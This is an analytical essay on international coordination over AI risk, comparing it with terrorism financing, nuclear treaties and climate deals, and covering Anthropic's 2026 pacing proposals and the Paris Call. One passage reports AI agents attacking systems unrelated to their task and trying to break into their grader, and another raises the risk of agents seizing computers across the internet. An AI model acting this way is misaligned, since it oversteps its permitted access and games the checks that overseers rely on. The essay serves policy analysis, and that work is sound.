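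These measures deal with a weakest-link problem. A Scottish court found that the bomb that killed 270 people on Pan Am Flight 103 and on the ground in 1988 had first left Malta on another flight. It then passed through Frankfurt to London, so good security at most airports on the route would not have been enough. Similarly, a terrorist can bank in whichever country has the weakest checks. Resolution 1540 does little about states that lack the money or expertise to comply, so the committee that oversees it tries to match them with others offering help.

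The Financial Action Task Force, a group of governments that sets rules against money laundering and terrorist financing, puts pressure on countries with poor controls by publishing lists of them. Banks then check transactions with those countries more carefully or avoid them. An IMF working paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold (2021) estimated that being on the milder "grey list" cuts the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. In *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022), the political scientist Julia Morse finds that listed countries adopt the required laws sooner. But adopting a law is easier than applying it, and some governments have used these laws against charities and critics. Unlike many sanctions, listing doesn't require any government to make a sacrifice, because banks penalise the country to protect themselves.

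Counter-terrorism is also hard to coordinate because one country's precautions may divert an attack to a neighbour, which the simple model leaves out. Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found a similar shift between types of attack in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993). After airports installed metal detectors in 1973, hijackings fell but other kinds of hostage-taking increased.

### Sorting AI risks by structure

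AI risks combine countries' and companies' efforts in at least three ways:

| Risk | How efforts combine | Closest precedent | What would help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by small groups | The least protected capable model matters most | Terrorist financing and Resolution 1540 | Minimum standards, help for weak members and pressure on outliers |
| Accidents that cross borders | Each developer adds to the total risk | Reactor safety | Shared lessons, liability and outside review |
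| A race between leaders | Restraint by one helps its rival | Climate change and arms races | Limits that each side can check |

AI misuse is much like terrorism. Suppose five companies' models each refuse a dangerous request 99 per cent of the time and a sixth company's model refuses it 50 per cent of the time. If someone tries all six once, the chance that every model refuses is about 48 per cent. Raising the best five to 99.9 per cent would increase this to only 50 per cent, whereas raising the sixth to 90 per cent would increase it to 86 per cent. Stricter safeguards at one company may also send the user elsewhere, as metal detectors sent hostage-takers elsewhere. The comparison applies only to models capable enough to help, so a careless developer matters more as its models catch up. An open-weight model can remain the weakest link permanently because nobody can recall it.

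**Accidents** are partly a free-riding problem. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, describes an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing website Hugging Face. A large group of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take control of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The developer would pay for only some of that damage but would pay the full cost of preventing it. The incentives are still better than for climate change, because a serious accident could ruin the company responsible and would probably hit its own country hard.

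**The race** between leading companies and countries has the worst incentives. Cutting emissions costs a country some money, but a country that slows its AI development may also fall behind a rival that could threaten it. The small number of leaders should help, because two countries can watch each other and retaliate much more easily than nearly 200 can. But the threat of retaliation works only if they expect to keep dealing with each other for a long time. A government that thinks the winner will gain a permanent advantage has less reason to worry about retaliation.

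How dangerous the two sides think the race is also matters. Suppose two countries get 5 each if they keep pace with each other, and otherwise the leader gets 10 and the other gets 0. If either one races, there is a chance *p* of a catastrophe that costs each of them 100. The first country then gets:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 5 | −100p |
| It races | 10 − 100p | 5 − 100p |

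If *p* is 1 per cent, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and end up with 4 instead of 5. This is again a prisoners' dilemma. If *p* is 10 per cent, a country that races alone gets 0, so it would rather hold back if its rival does too, but racing is still better than falling behind if the rival races. Above 5 per cent in this example, the problem is therefore one of assurance, which Barrett finds easier for states to solve.

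Nobody knows how close AI is to such a catastrophe. In *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested how this kind of uncertainty affects cooperation. People in groups of ten could contribute money to a common fund, and everyone in the group suffered a large loss if the fund did not reach a threshold. Most groups succeeded when they knew the exact threshold, but groups that knew only its range almost always failed, because each person hoped that a little less would be enough. AI companies disagree with outside evaluators about whether existing models have crossed danger thresholds, so their situation is closer to that of the groups that failed.

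### Proposals to slow the race

If the race between AI companies is a free-riding problem, we would expect many people in it to want everyone to slow down but to do little to slow down alone. This is roughly what happened in 2026. In July, employees of the leading AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 people eventually signed, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They wrote that AI companies might soon automate AI research and that capabilities could then outrun people's ability to control them, but that each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of controlling the pace of AI development.

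Amodei's September essay divided the problem into what one company can do, what companies in democracies can do together, and what needs a global agreement. Anthropic would take the first step alone by giving outside evaluators access similar to its employees'. Joint limits on speed would need government support, partly because the law makes some coordination between companies difficult. Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, reports that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had argued against a slowdown two days earlier, and neither the US nor the Chinese government joined in.

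A company gives up very little by publicly supporting a joint slowdown, so the later proposals are a better test. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks for American legislation covering risk assessments, independent testing, outside evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and broader measures to control the pace. For the speed limit, he suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to develop its successors. The government could also block training or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

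Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic also took steps of its own. It postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. It stopped general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, and moved more than 100 people from other work to safety. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve future ones. Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

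The effect on overall progress is probably small. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that the training delay will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, since the company's research continues. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's forecasting model to estimate the effect of waiting periods. A 60-day wait after every new AI model would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because researchers would keep working with the previous AI model. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. These estimates depend on uncertain assumptions about how much AI speeds up research, but the four-month estimate would have to be too low by a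 factor of three for the delay to reach one year.

A company that was simply free-riding would not delay unilaterally, so Anthropic must have had other reasons. Some of its measures protect the company itself, for example by making its model weights harder to steal. Amodei also describes a "race to the top", in which good practices at one company put pressure on the rest. When new employees choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies often become more interested in it. It is plausible that this pressure spreads practices that are inexpensive and visible. It is much less likely to produce a year's delay, which could lose a company its market position.

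Critics disagree about what Anthropic's restraint is worth. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the proposed legislation but points out that a company can only lead a race to the top by racing towards superintelligence, which encourages others to race too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the leading company decide the speed. The Soviet Union objected to the Baruch Plan on similar grounds.

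A national law would stop American companies from free-riding on one another. But *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that American legislation has largely stalled, though this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson describes how in May 2026 the White House postponed even a voluntary scheme for reviewing new models. He quotes President Trump as saying that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that. Trump signed a weaker version in June.

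A law would also not end the race with China. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He wants to cooperate with China on safety while keeping export controls on chips. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. That is far longer than the American lead, so it would probably require an agreement with China. He would pause research immediately to show that the United States is serious, then negotiate, and resume only if China was determined to race regardless. The disagreement is largely about how hard the safety problem is. The United States might be able to use its lead if a year or two is enough to solve it, but if it takes a decade, no country can solve it by slowing down alone.

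### The Paris Call and its absentees

On 9 November 2026 President Macron hosted a meeting in Paris that produced a declaration describing safe AI as a shared responsibility (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026). The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories. The countries are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and the companies include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) counted six countries and ten companies the next day, so the list may have been changing.

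The signatories promise to work on common methods for evaluating models, publish non-sensitive results and strengthen warnings about serious incidents. Developers also commit to being able to shut down models they control and to supporting independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves a company considerable room to decline. The declaration sets no common limit on risk and no penalty for signatories that ignore its terms.

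This fits Barrett's distinction between coordination and enforcement. Common tests and incident reports are more useful if others adopt them, and a company gives up little by taking part. A limit on capabilities would be expensive to obey and tempting to break, and the Paris signatories did not attempt to set one. But the theory does not explain why the United States, China, Google and Meta did not make even these modest promises. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion without signing. His government had already agreed on an incident channel with China, so it does not object to sharing warnings as such. It may prefer arrangements it can control, since it had rejected new global governance at the UN in September.

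The missing signatures matter most for misuse. If Google or Meta has weaker safeguards than the signatories, better safeguards elsewhere will not compensate. Hugging Face's signature is useful here because it hosts so many open-weight models. Developers who signed also acknowledged the danger of techniques that strip safeguards from a model. They said they wanted to preserve the benefits of open-weight development, but did not explain how they would do so while addressing that danger.

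The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, wants an agreement that includes every country. In *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026), Al Jazeera reports that on 23 November he called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. The NPT took about three years of serious negotiation, and by then both superpowers wanted it. A year might be enough to agree on definitions of incidents or on help for countries with little expertise, but it is very unlikely to be enough to agree on limits for the two leading powers, particularly if every other country also has to approve the text.

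### The argument from shared fear

Afina and Lewis, writing for the London think tank Chatham House in June 2023, argued that deep fear of nuclear war after Hiroshima and Nagasaki was one of the main reasons for founding the IAEA and negotiating the NPT. They saw no hard scientific evidence that AI could cause a comparable catastrophe, and thought that talk of one was distracting people from harms that had already happened. They suggested an international body modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses scientific evidence for governments. The UN General Assembly created a similar scientific panel on AI in August 2025.

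The evidence has changed a good deal since 2023. AI agents have broken into real systems without anyone asking them to, and the people who build the most advanced models are among those most worried about them. Ferguson cites a poll in which about two-thirds of Americans, including 60 per cent of Trump's voters, were concerned about the rapid development of AI, and 76 per cent of Americans thought it needed regulation. The UN Security Council's September meeting and the American channel with China suggest that governments have noticed too.

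But no AI accident has yet killed enough people to make the danger obvious to everyone. People also worry about different things. Stanton lists extinction, mass unemployment, loss of human control and cyberattacks, and each would need a different policy. A voter who opposes AI because of jobs or data centres may have no interest in a treaty with China. This makes fear of AI less useful to negotiators than fear of nuclear war, which concerned one kind of weapon.

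Fear also did less to produce nuclear cooperation than Afina and Lewis suggest. Many people had seen photographs of Hiroshima by 1946, yet the Baruch Plan failed that year and the Soviet Union hurried to build its own bomb. It feared an American monopoly more than the weapon itself. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, which had shown both leaders how easily they could be destroyed. Fear of the technology encourages restraint, but countries race when they are afraid that a rival will get it first. Trump's remark about leading China and Amodei's warning about authoritarian states suggest that fear of a rival is still very strong in AI.

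Ferguson hopes that the United States and China can reach a détente on AI without first having their own missile crisis. They may not get such a clear warning. CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* argues that AI is less like a nuclear explosion than like nuclear winter, the slow and uncertain climate disruption that could follow a nuclear war. On this view, AI does its damage gradually, for example by spreading disinformation and weakening trust in democratic institutions. Scientists have warned for decades that greenhouse gases also do gradual damage, and governments have believed them but have not cut emissions nearly fast enough.
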